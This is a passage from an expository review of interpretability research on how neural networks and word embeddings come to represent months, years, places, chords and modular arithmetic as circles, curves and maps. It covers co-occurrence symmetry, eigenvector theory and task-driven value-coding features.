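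Their SAEs also appear to use the overlaps differently from the Wikipedia autoencoder, in which "December" directly raises the readout of "Christmas". When the SAE encoder had its own directions, its vector for one feature was usually almost perpendicular to the decoder directions of other features often active with it. The encoder could therefore detect each feature with little interference, even though the decoder directions overlapped.

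Costa and Tolooshams caution that their measure describes features learned by an SAE, not true concepts like those supplied in the autoencoder experiments. From the same activations, one SAE design learned nearly perpendicular directions and another learned directions with positive overlaps, so neither arrangement can simply be attributed to Pythia. As of September 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the Bag-of-Words experiments, although Prieto and colleagues have made their code public.

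## Why co-occurrence that depends on distance produces circles

An autoencoder trained on passages has to reconstruct several months at once, but the circles in language models appear at tokens that name a single month. Word embeddings avoid this mismatch because each word has one vector and no other month needs to be present. Algorithms such as word2vec pull together the vectors of words that occur near each other and push unrelated ones apart, so the embeddings depend only on how often pairs of words co-occur. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Dhruva Karkada, Daniel Korchinski and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) derives the circle of months from these pair statistics.

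### Word vectors as eigenvectors

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If the words are unrelated, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure departures from this with a matrix whose entries are

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry is 0 if two words co-occur as often as they would by chance, 1 if they co-occur three times as often as that, and −0.67 if they co-occur half as often. It is close to the pointwise mutual information (PMI), log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), which is 0, 1.10 and −0.69 in the same three cases. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), Levy and Goldberg connected word2vec with the PMI matrix in 2014.

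In an earlier paper, from 2025, Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately learns the vectors whose dot products are closest to the entries of M in squared error. The Eckart–Young theorem, which gave the best linear autoencoder, also shows how to build these vectors from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list v of numbers, one for each word, that M only rescales, so Mv = λv for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. An embedding with m dimensions uses the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and word i has the coordinate √λ vᵢ along each of them. Components with larger eigenvalues therefore spread the words further apart, whereas the linear autoencoder gave equal weight to every component it kept.

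Research on linear networks had already linked data of this kind to circles. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes how Saxe and colleagues split learning in deep linear networks that start from small random weights into separate one-dimensional problems, which they solved exactly. The solutions require squared error and perpendicular inputs, whereas language models normally train with cross-entropy. In 2019 Saxe and colleagues also showed that a linear model develops a circular representation when it learns from artificial data based on a repeating lattice. This result did not establish whether ordinary text is regular enough to produce circles.

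Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, about 2.7 billion words in all. They included only the 25,000 most frequent words and gave more weight to closer pairs.

### From equal intervals to a circle

Suppose the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same entry in M as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. We can number the months from 0 to 11 and write C(a) for the entry for months a steps apart, counting December and January as one step apart. The 12 × 12 block of M for the months is then a circulant matrix, which means that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

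The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves, whatever the values of C. To see why, take a wave that completes k cycles in a year, with the value cos(30°kj) for month j. Multiplying it by the matrix gives, for month j,

Σₐ C(a) cos(30°k(j + a)) = cos(30°kj) Σₐ C(a) cos(30°ka) − sin(30°kj) Σₐ C(a) sin(30°ka)

The last sum is zero, because a step forward and a step back have the same C but opposite sines. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

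λₖ = Σₐ C(a) cos(30°ka)

so the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The same calculation works for the sine wave and gives the same eigenvalue. Frequencies from 1 to 5 therefore each supply a cosine and a sine with equal eigenvalues. At frequency 6 there is only one wave, which alternates between +1 and −1, and at frequency 0 there is a constant, which disappears when PCA subtracts the mean.

If the pair with one cycle per year has the largest eigenvalue, the first two coordinates of month j are

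√(λ₁/6) cos(30°j) and √(λ₁/6) sin(30°j)

These points lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. If the two eigenvalues differed, the points would lie on an ellipse.

Symmetry is enough to produce the waves, but the months appear in calendar order only if co-occurrence also falls as the interval between them grows. If months five steps apart co-occurred most, the pair of waves with frequency 5 would come first and would put January between June and August.

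If the months were interchangeable, as the standard account assumes features are, every pair would co-occur equally often. In the same calculation, all eleven eigenvalues besides that of the constant vector would then be equal. The months would form a regular simplex, and no plane or order would stand out. In real text, moving every month forward by the same number of steps leaves the co-occurrence matrix nearly unchanged, but swapping only January and July changes it. The relabelling argument therefore fails for months, and the circle reflects the remaining symmetry under shifts.

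### Exponential decay and ripples

In the Wikipedia data, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval. Karkada and colleagues give the year a length of 2, so that neighbouring months are 1/6 apart, and write

C(Δ) = Σₙ exp(−|Δ + 2n| / σ)

where n runs over all whole numbers and σ sets how slowly the co-occurrence declines. The sum is there because a "January" near "April" may refer to this January, the next one or the one before. For a large number of evenly spaced points, the wave with k cycles per year has the amplitude

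aₖ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²))

The table gives the amplitudes for σ = 1, along with the exact values for twelve months. Only the ratios between amplitudes are meaningful, because the overall scale depends on how closely the points are spaced.

| Cycles per year | Amplitude, very many points | Amplitude, twelve months | Share of variance, twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 17% |
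| 3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 9% |

Frequencies 4 to 6 contain the remaining 13%. The first two components follow the yearly wave, so plotting them gives a circle. The third component completes two cycles a year, so the ring rises and falls twice, like the edge of a saddle. This would explain why the rings of months in Mistral and in the Wikipedia autoencoders were not flat. The higher frequencies add finer ripples.

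A faster decline makes the amplitudes more equal. At σ = 0.1, the plane of the circle would contain only 26% of the variance, similar to the earlier example where the months were nearly perpendicular.

The measured entries followed the exponential curve closely except on the diagonal, which compares each month with itself. Adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises every eigenvalue by that amount, so the waves and their order stay the same. But each wave's share of the variance changes, so the curve predicts the shape better than it predicts those shares.

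### Open curves for years

Years do not wrap around, since 1700 is not next to 2020. Each entry in the matrix for years still depends only on the interval between two years, but the rows are no longer cyclic shifts of one another. Karkada and colleagues show that when co-occurrence declines exponentially with the interval, the eigenvectors satisfy the equation of a simple oscillator. They are therefore still waves, but the two ends of the range of years restrict which frequencies can occur.

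With σ = 1, the three strongest waves complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles over the period, with amplitudes of 0.63, 0.41 and 0.28. No two waves have the same frequency, so plotting the second against the first gives an open horseshoe instead of a circle. This fits the shape of the years in GPT-2.

The theory also predicts the Lissajous curve that each pair of components should trace. The Wikipedia embeddings for years follow these curves, apart from kinks at the two world wars. The symmetry requires years to be interchangeable, but the war years are not, because many articles discuss them. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates traced the closed curves expected of a cycle.

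### Maps and linear probes

Places on a map vary in two dimensions and are not evenly spaced, so for the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence declines exponentially with distance and calculated the eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, so neighbouring states have similar values. The researchers found similar patterns in Wikipedia word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B.

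This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months. The researchers chose the two parameters of the decline by eye and compared coloured maps without giving a score. They also left out the strongest component in Gemma because it separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

The waves explain how Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes could recover dates and latitudes, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line:

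x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

for x between −1 and 1. For many evenly spaced points on a cycle, the slowest wave accounts for 61% of the variance of x, the first five frequencies for 89% and the first ten for 94%. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components available to the probe. Their proof covers only places that wrap around, but they tested it on the years from 1900 to 2020, using half the years to fit the probe. The error on those years fell as predicted. On the other years, it jumped when the number of components reached the number of training examples, which is a common effect of overfitting and disappeared when the researchers penalised large weights in the probe.

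A model may therefore have only a set of waves, which the probe combines to get the coordinate, and no feature that directly encodes the value of the latitude or date.

### How closely the months fit

The main comparison with a language model uses Gemma 2 2B. Karkada and colleagues gave it the prompt "The month of the year is", followed by each month, and recorded the activation at the last token. These activations formed the predicted ring, even though the prediction came from Wikipedia counts, not the model. They describe the agreement as excellent, but for the months, they show it only in plots and don't measure it.

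"May" was a problem for the word embeddings, which have to represent the month and the verb with one vector, so the researchers left it out when calculating the principal components. Gemma also misplaced May when given the word alone. With the longer prompt, the distortion faded from layer to layer, so the model can use context to correct errors that come from the pair statistics, a process the theory doesn't describe.

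Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit for months in a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. They kept only the uses of "may" that looked like dates, about one in six. The interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in the matrix entries. In the first four components, the cosine between each month's predicted and actual position averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months. The eigenvalues that should come in equal pairs were 2.17 and 1.59 for the yearly wave, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the next frequency, so the symmetry is only approximate. Both the predictions and the embeddings come from the same matrix, so the test measures how close that matrix is to circulant and does not show that the theory can forecast a new dataset.

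In the Wikipedia data, M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. This violates the assumption that M contains the dot products of one set of vectors with one another, because such a matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues. Embedding algorithms such as word2vec avoid this problem by giving each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Karkada and colleagues show that the Gram matrix of the word vectors then has the same eigenvectors as M, and its eigenvalues are the absolute values of M's. Waves still result if the positive and negative parts of M each depend only on the interval, which is roughly true of the months. But fitting the curve to M itself gives the wrong overall scale, so the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

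### Deleting every pair of months

So far the circle has come from the 144 entries of M that relate months to months. Karkada and colleagues tested what happens without them. They replaced the measured co-occurrence of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which sets the whole block to zero, and left the rest of the 25,000 × 25,000 matrix as it was. (Their abstract speaks of removing all sentences in which two months occur together. The experiment edits the matrix instead, so those sentences still contribute all their other word pairs.)

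In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, with May again excluded from the PCA. The dot products between months were close to the original co-occurrence values, even though the researchers had deleted those values before computing the vectors.

An embedding with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the zeros exactly, but one with 1,000 can keep only the strongest patterns in the matrix, and these patterns fill in the deleted block.

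### The hidden season

Those patterns come from other words that depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year that a text is about. Each seasonal word i has its own peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

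where g is highest at zero, falls towards the opposite time of year and averages zero over the year. Apart from the shared season, the words occur independently. Averaging over the year then gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over all times u. Co-occurrence therefore depends only on the distance between two words' peak times. The symmetry that was an assumption for the months follows from the model, and it applies to every seasonal word.

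For example, suppose g is a cosine wave with a height of 0.5, so that each word is 50% more common than average at its peak and 50% less common half a year later. Then K is a cosine wave with a height of 0.125. Two words with the same peak co-occur 12.5% more often than chance, and two with opposite peaks 12.5% less often. For effects this small, the entries of M are nearly equal to K, and the yearly wave for N evenly spread words has an eigenvalue of about N/16:

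| Seasonal words, including the months | Eigenvalue of the yearly wave | Largest possible change from deleting the month pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 120 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 75 | 0.75 |

The last column follows from Weyl's inequality, which says that adding or subtracting a matrix changes each eigenvalue by at most that matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If the months were the only seasonal words, deleting their pairs would remove the wave entirely, but with 1,200 seasonal words, it changes the eigenvalue by at most 1%. A related theorem by Davis and Kahan shows that the eigenvectors also change little if the gaps between eigenvalues are much larger than the change to the matrix.

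Writing out Mv = λv for a single word makes the effect more concrete:

vᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ vⱼ

December's coordinate is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the words it occurs with. In the last row of the table, deleting the month pairs removes only 12 of 1,200 terms from this sum. December and January stay close together because they occur with the same other words.

Words also differ in many ways unrelated to the seasons. In a second model, Karkada and colleagues gave each word a peak time and several yes-or-no attributes, and assumed that all of these affected co-occurrence independently. The logarithm in the PMI turns the product of these effects into a sum. The seasonal waves and the attributes then occupy perpendicular subspaces, and the circle is unchanged.

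### Seasonal words and number words

If the hidden season explains the result, only seasonal words should restore the circle. Karkada and colleagues tested this with small matrices that contained the twelve months and a few other words, again with every month pair set to zero. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in the right order, and a hundred reproduced the deleted month-pair values very accurately. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not produce the right order.

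The researchers chose the seasonal words in a way that makes this test easier to pass. They looked for words whose similarity to the twelve month vectors followed a yearly wave in calendar order, so they had already used the order they were trying to recover. The experiment with the full vocabulary is better evidence because it involved no such selection. Adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly than adding seasonal ones.

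### What the deletion means for explanations based on month pairs

Direct co-occurrence between months can produce a circle, but a circle can also form without it. January lies next to February partly because the vector for "January" reflects everything that people write about in January, and much of that also appears with "February".

This also helps with the difficulty that a token names only one month. In the hidden-variable model, the token's vector can have the right position even if no other month is active or mentioned nearby.

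The experiment doesn't rule out constructive interference, provided the interference can come from the whole vocabulary. The best linear autoencoder depends on the covariance matrix of all the words, and the month pairs are also a tiny part of that matrix. Prieto and colleagues found a circle in the data for the twelve months alone, which shows that the month pairs contain the order, but not that their autoencoder relied on those pairs. A simple way to test whether it did would be to set the covariances between months to zero before computing the best linear autoencoder.

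The deletion experiment covers only word embeddings. Training a language model on text without such pairs would be a stronger test, because a transformer can also learn from longer combinations of words. Karkada and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models learn pairwise correlations before more complex ones, which would let the circle form early in training. This is a reason to expect the theory to carry over to language models, but they have no proof that it does.

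### Bach's chords and the night sky

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries. The twelve calendar shifts form a group, a set of moves that can be combined and undone. If a group of moves leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, the coordinates of the words come from the group's irreducible representations, the smallest blocks into which its action can be divided. For calendar shifts, these blocks are the cosine and sine pairs.

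A new test with a finite group used the 24 major and minor chords. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion swaps major and minor chords. If neither operation changes the co-occurrence statistics, the major chords should form one circle and the minor chords another of the same size in the same plane.

The test used about 24,000 chords from 371 chorales by Bach. A matrix with perfect symmetry under both kinds of move has only 19 independent entries, compared with 300 in the real matrix, but it accounted for 82% of the real matrix's variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure. In the strongest plane, the average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.98.

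Neighbours in that plane are a fifth (seven semitones) apart rather than one semitone, so they form the circle of fifths from music theory. This order corresponds to a wave with frequency 5 instead of 1. Chords and months share the symmetry of a twelve-step cycle but have different orders around the circle because different intervals are common in their data. The same circle of fifths appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91 in a layer that the researchers picked because its leading components fitted the pattern well.

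The third case was a sphere. Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that large language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. If the relation between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle. The three with the lowest frequency give the object's position on the sphere, and the next five add finer variation, as the second frequency does for the months.

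Storan and colleagues found this sequence in five of the seven models they examined. In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine with the predicted positions was 0.92 for the slowest harmonics and 0.73 for the next group, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. GPT-OSS-120B showed only weak traces of the pattern.

It is less clear that the sphere in these models came from co-occurrence. In general Wikipedia text, how often two objects co-occurred had almost no relation to the angle between them (a correlation of 0.01). The researchers then searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which that relation was statistically significant. Embeddings from these books had a cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 when the objects were shuffled. Selecting books by this relation made such a result more likely, although the researchers note that a correlation alone does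 not ensure a sphere. In simulations, a perfectly symmetric corpus of the same size usually did no better than the books, and matching Mistral's accuracy took about 32 to 64 times as much text. A large model's training data could well include that much text about stargazing, but the model could also have learned the positions from star catalogues, which list them directly.

### Parallelograms from yes-or-no attributes

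*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a closely related explanation for analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. It describes each word by a list of attributes, such as royal or not and male or female. Each attribute is +1 or −1 and affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values are equally common, attribute k multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + sₖ if they share its value and by 1 − sₖ if they don't.

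The PMI takes the logarithm of these factors and adds them up. For two words with attribute values αᵢₖ and αⱼₖ, the result is

PMIᵢⱼ = constant + Σₖ γₖ αᵢₖ αⱼₖ, where γₖ = ½ log((1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ))

Word vectors with coordinates √γₖ αᵢₖ reproduce this sum exactly. Changing an attribute from −1 to +1 moves any word by 2√γₖ along the same axis, whatever its other attributes are. The step from man to woman therefore equals the step from king to queen, and the four words form a parallelogram.

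The logarithm is essential when the embedding has many dimensions. Without it, the matrix also has eigenvectors for products of attributes, such as "royal and male", and these distort the parallelograms. On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, embeddings based on the logarithm of the Wikipedia co-occurrence ratio were more accurate than those based on the ratio itself.

Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that these analogies also survive when pairs such as king and queen no longer appear together in the training data. In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, eight attributes give 256 possible words. Each word has one partner that differs only in gender, so removing those pairs changes one of the 256 entries in each row of the matrix. When the researchers deleted the matching pairs from the Wikipedia matrix, accuracy fell very little.

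Unlike the vocabulary of any real language, the model's vocabulary starts with a word for every combination of attributes. However, the parallelograms persisted in simulations with twelve attributes after the researchers discarded 85% of the words and added noise. The model also leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and based on it we would expect cleaner parallelograms than Li and colleagues found in Gemma.

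### Hierarchies

Neither circles nor independent attributes describe a taxonomy, in which a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal. A very regular taxonomy would still fit the method. Suppose M has the value 1 for each word with itself, 0.6 for robin with sparrow and for salmon with trout, and 0.2 for any bird with any fish. Apart from the constant, the eigenvectors are:

| Robin | Sparrow | Salmon | Trout | Eigenvalue |
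|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

The strongest component separates birds from fish, and two weaker ones separate the species within each group. This matrix also has a symmetry, since swapping robin with sparrow, or both birds with both fish, leaves it unchanged.

The results of Park, Choe and colleagues on categories go beyond this example. They include vectors for general concepts such as "bird" and "animal", and people use "animal" and "robin" differently, so no symmetry of the text exchanges the two words. Real taxonomies also have many more branches in some places than in others. Karkada and colleagues say that the geometry of hierarchical concepts remains unexplained, and that a theory covering it together with circles and parallelograms would be desirable. Korchinski and colleagues suggest starting from artificial languages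 with a built-in random hierarchy, and leave open whether co-occurrence alone is enough to reveal the hierarchy.

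## Circles and maps that a task creates without correlated inputs

Networks can also arrange numbers in circles when no numbers tend to occur together in the training data. The standard example is modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 12, 9 + 5 is 2. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the usual dataset, which contains every pair of numbers (a, b) with the answer c = (a + b) mod p. Researchers train a network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest.

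In the full dataset, every number appears with every other number equally often. Each number also appears equally often with every answer, because for any a and c only one b makes the sum correct. The co-occurrence matrix of Karkada and colleagues would therefore be zero for all these pairs, and their theory would predict no circle. The data have a pattern only in combinations of two numbers and their answer. A random training sample adds chance variation to the pair counts, but this variation is unrelated to the order of the numbers.

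### Why sines and cosines make the task easy

Suppose a network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It can then add two numbers by adding their angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On a clock with k = 1, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network needs no separate rule for wrapping around, because the two angles add to 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60 degrees.

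To choose an answer, the network can score every candidate c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a prime p, this score reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer. For each c, the score is a weighted sum of two numbers the network has already computed, so a linear output layer can compute it.

With p = 113, a common choice in this research, a single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. With the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 at equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

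### How researchers found the circles

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly long before it can solve new ones. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and used PCA to plot the vectors it had learned for the numbers. The plots showed no structure while the network had only memorised its examples, and a circle appeared when it began to solve new sums.

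Their explanation is simplest for ordinary addition in a network that first adds its two input vectors. If the vectors for the numbers are evenly spaced along a line, the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8. A network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will therefore also answer 14 for 5 + 9, even if it has never seen that pair. If the vectors lie on a circle, the sum of two vectors points at half their combined angle or in the opposite direction. The sums for pairs with the same answer therefore fall on one line through the centre, though at different distances from the centre.

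Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it began to solve new sums after about 10,000 passes through the data. It used the frequencies in the example above. A weighted sum of the terms cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variance in its output scores. When the researchers restricted its neuron activations to ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each frequency, the loss fell by half. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

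The networks did not generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours the solution with sines and cosines because that solution needs smaller weights than memorising the answers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites a related argument by Muşat that weight decay stops the output layer from fitting each pair separately, which pushes the embeddings into an orderly arrangement.

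*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) tests more directly whether the circles help, by comparing networks that start with different embeddings of the numbers. A network given sines and cosines generalised to unseen sums at the same time as it learned its training examples. Networks given one-hot codes, or general-purpose embeddings of integers from a GPT model, generalised only after a delay.

### The task determines the order

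The numbers around these circles are often not in counting order. At frequency 14, neighbouring numbers on the circle differ by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 41, they differ by 11. The network of Nanda and colleagues has five circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

All of these orders are equally compatible with addition. If a + b = c, then 8a + 8b = 8c, so multiplying all the numbers by 8 leaves every sum correct. But swapping just two numbers makes some sums wrong. The relabelling argument from the standard account therefore applies to a few reorderings, while most others change the loss.

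A different task on the same numbers produces another order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks trained on modular multiplication use this method, with only a few frequencies when the numbers are ordered by exponent. Earlier analyses assumed the usual order and found a mixture of all frequencies. With zero left out, the pair statistics are equally flat for both tasks, so they cannot explain why the orders differ.

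### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Prieto and colleagues describe the difference between these circles and the ring of months in their autoencoders as a difference between two kinds of feature:

- A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can read from the activation, such as whether the current token is "cat".
- A value-coding feature is a number v that a linear function can read, so that w · h + b is close to v for some direction w and constant b.

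Presence-coding features have no required arrangement. On their account, such features form a shape when correlations in the data and a shortage of dimensions put them in linear superposition. Value-coding features produce a shape without any superposition, whenever someone plots inputs by the features' values. For example, two coordinates give a map, and a cosine and a sine give a circle.

The definitions separate the two kinds less sharply than this suggests. A linear function of a one-hot code for 113 numbers can output any value for each number, such as its cosine, by giving each number its own weight. A good linear fit is therefore evidence of a value-coding feature only if it also works for inputs the probe has not seen, or if changing the feature affects the output as expected.

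### Sums and city directions

Prieto and colleagues trained one network on numbers and another on cities. The first added two numbers modulo 113. It gave each number a learned vector of length 100, joined the vectors of the two inputs and passed the result through three layers of 200 ReLU neurons. The second had one layer of 200 ReLU neurons. It received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to choose which of eight directions, such as north or south-west, led from one to the other. No pair of numbers or cities appeared more than once across the training and validation data.

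Directions are easy to compute from coordinates, since subtracting one longitude from another shows which city is further west. The network never received any coordinates, so the researchers tested whether it had learned them. They fitted a linear probe to the vectors of some of the cities and used it to predict the locations of the others. The average R² was 0.98 on these held-out cities, whose locations the probe could not have memorised.

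They then replaced part of each vector with its average over all inputs and measured accuracy on the test pairs:

| Part of the vectors kept | City directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 97.94% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.16% | 93.99% |
| Everything except the value-coding subspace | 22.43% | 3.11% |

Keeping only the value-coding subspace, which is less than a tenth of the dimensions, preserves most of the accuracy. But without the rest of the vector, the networks' loss rose from 0.05 to 0.29 for the cities and from 0.0001 to 0.16 for addition, so their outputs became less certain even when correct. Removing the same number of random dimensions would be a useful control, though removing a random pair would be unlikely to reduce accuracy from 98% to 22%.

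These results show that the network uses coordinates, but its vectors may not look like a map without the probe. The published plot shows a map because it projects the vectors onto the two directions that the probe found. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 cities, which appeared only as code numbers. PCA gave a different picture for each task, such as threads for distances, a curved surface for angles and scattered clusters for compass directions. Linear probes could still recover the coordinates in most cases. When one model learned all seven tasks, PCA showed a recognisable world map. A single task may therefore require readable coordinates without making them the main source of variation.

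### Counting characters before a line break

Modular addition and compass directions are artificial tasks, but language models also have to compute with quantities that no word in the text expresses. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and decide whether the next word fits. Its input tokens are not labelled with their lengths.

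The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and averaged the activations for each character count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which formed a twisting curve. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so the count meets the definition of a value-coding feature. But the probe's accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line.

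One of the two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the curvature is resolution. If equally spaced counts lay on a straight line from the origin, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Using 150 perpendicular directions would avoid this but take up too many dimensions. A curve through six dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts distinguishable.

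The other reason is that a model can rotate a curve. The dot product of two points on a circle is the cosine of the difference between their angles, so rotating one of them first gives

cos(u − v + s)

where u and v are the angles and s is the rotation. This is largest when the two quantities differ by a chosen amount. With numbers on a line, the dot product is just their product, which keeps growing and has no peak at any particular difference. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that compare tokens and move information between them) that shift the curve for the current count along the curve for line width. Their attention to the previous line break peaks when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads use different shifts, and together they estimate how many characters remain.

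Three kinds of intervention support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a break, even when the replacement was limited to the six dimensions. When the researchers inserted "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, into ordinary text, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the prediction failed. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

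The curve also has ripples, meaning the similarity between two counts falls with distance, becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduce this by taking points on a circle that are similar only to their neighbours and keeping the strongest eigenvectors of the similarity matrix. That matrix is circulant, like the one for months, so its eigenvectors are waves regardless of why neighbours are similar. We therefore cannot tell from ripples whether a shape came from word statistics or from the demands of a task.

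### Does co-occurrence tell the two sources apart?

By the criterion that Prieto and colleagues propose, a shape whose neighbouring members often occur together probably reflects correlated features in superposition. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the model has probably learned value-coding features for its task. The table applies this criterion to cases where the source is known:

| Case | Do neighbours occur together more often? | Source according to the criterion | Actual source |
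|---|---|---|---|
| Months in the Wikipedia autoencoder | yes | co-occurrence | co-occurrence |
| Numbers in modular addition | no | task | task |
| US cities in the direction task | no | task | task |
| Months in word embeddings, with all month pairs deleted | no | task | co-occurrence with other words |

The criterion fails in the last case because the order of the months comes from the other words they appear with. Comparing everything each member occurs with, instead of only the other members, would fix this, but it also changes the result for the cities. A city in the far north-west is north-west of almost every partner, so it appears with that answer far more often than a city in Florida does. Nearby cities have similar answers, so the pair statistics between cities and answers already contain a rough map. Modular addition is a cleaner example because each number is uncorrelated even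 with the answer.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) provides a more natural test, using a model trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. A taxi passes nearby intersections one after another, so co-occurrence along a route would suggest an arrangement like the street map. The model's directions for intersections cluster mainly by which moves are legal next, and more weakly by closeness on the map. Here the criterion correctly implies that something besides co-occurrence within routes matters. But the legal moves are the tokens that follow each intersection, so under the wider version of the criterion, the clusters would again count as an effect of co-occurrence.

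Character counts raise a different problem because they are not inputs. Successive tokens in a line have successive counts, so nearby counts occur close together. The evidence that the counts serve a task comes from interventions on the model and does not depend on what the criterion implies.

### The months in a language model

Co-occurrence and arithmetic could both produce the ring of months in a language model. Nearby months occur in similar text, and a circle would also help the model work out which month comes four months after November. The criterion favours co-occurrence because it is clearly present, but arithmetic could also contribute.

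The calendar order of the month and weekday rings is weak evidence that co-occurrence created them. For addition modulo 12, a circle at frequency 5 works as well as one at frequency 1, and it would put January next to June and August. For weekdays, three circles work equally well. If addition alone had created the rings, and each used a single frequency that gave every member its own position, both would be in calendar order about one time in six. Other tasks, such as judging whether a month is warm, would also favour calendar order.

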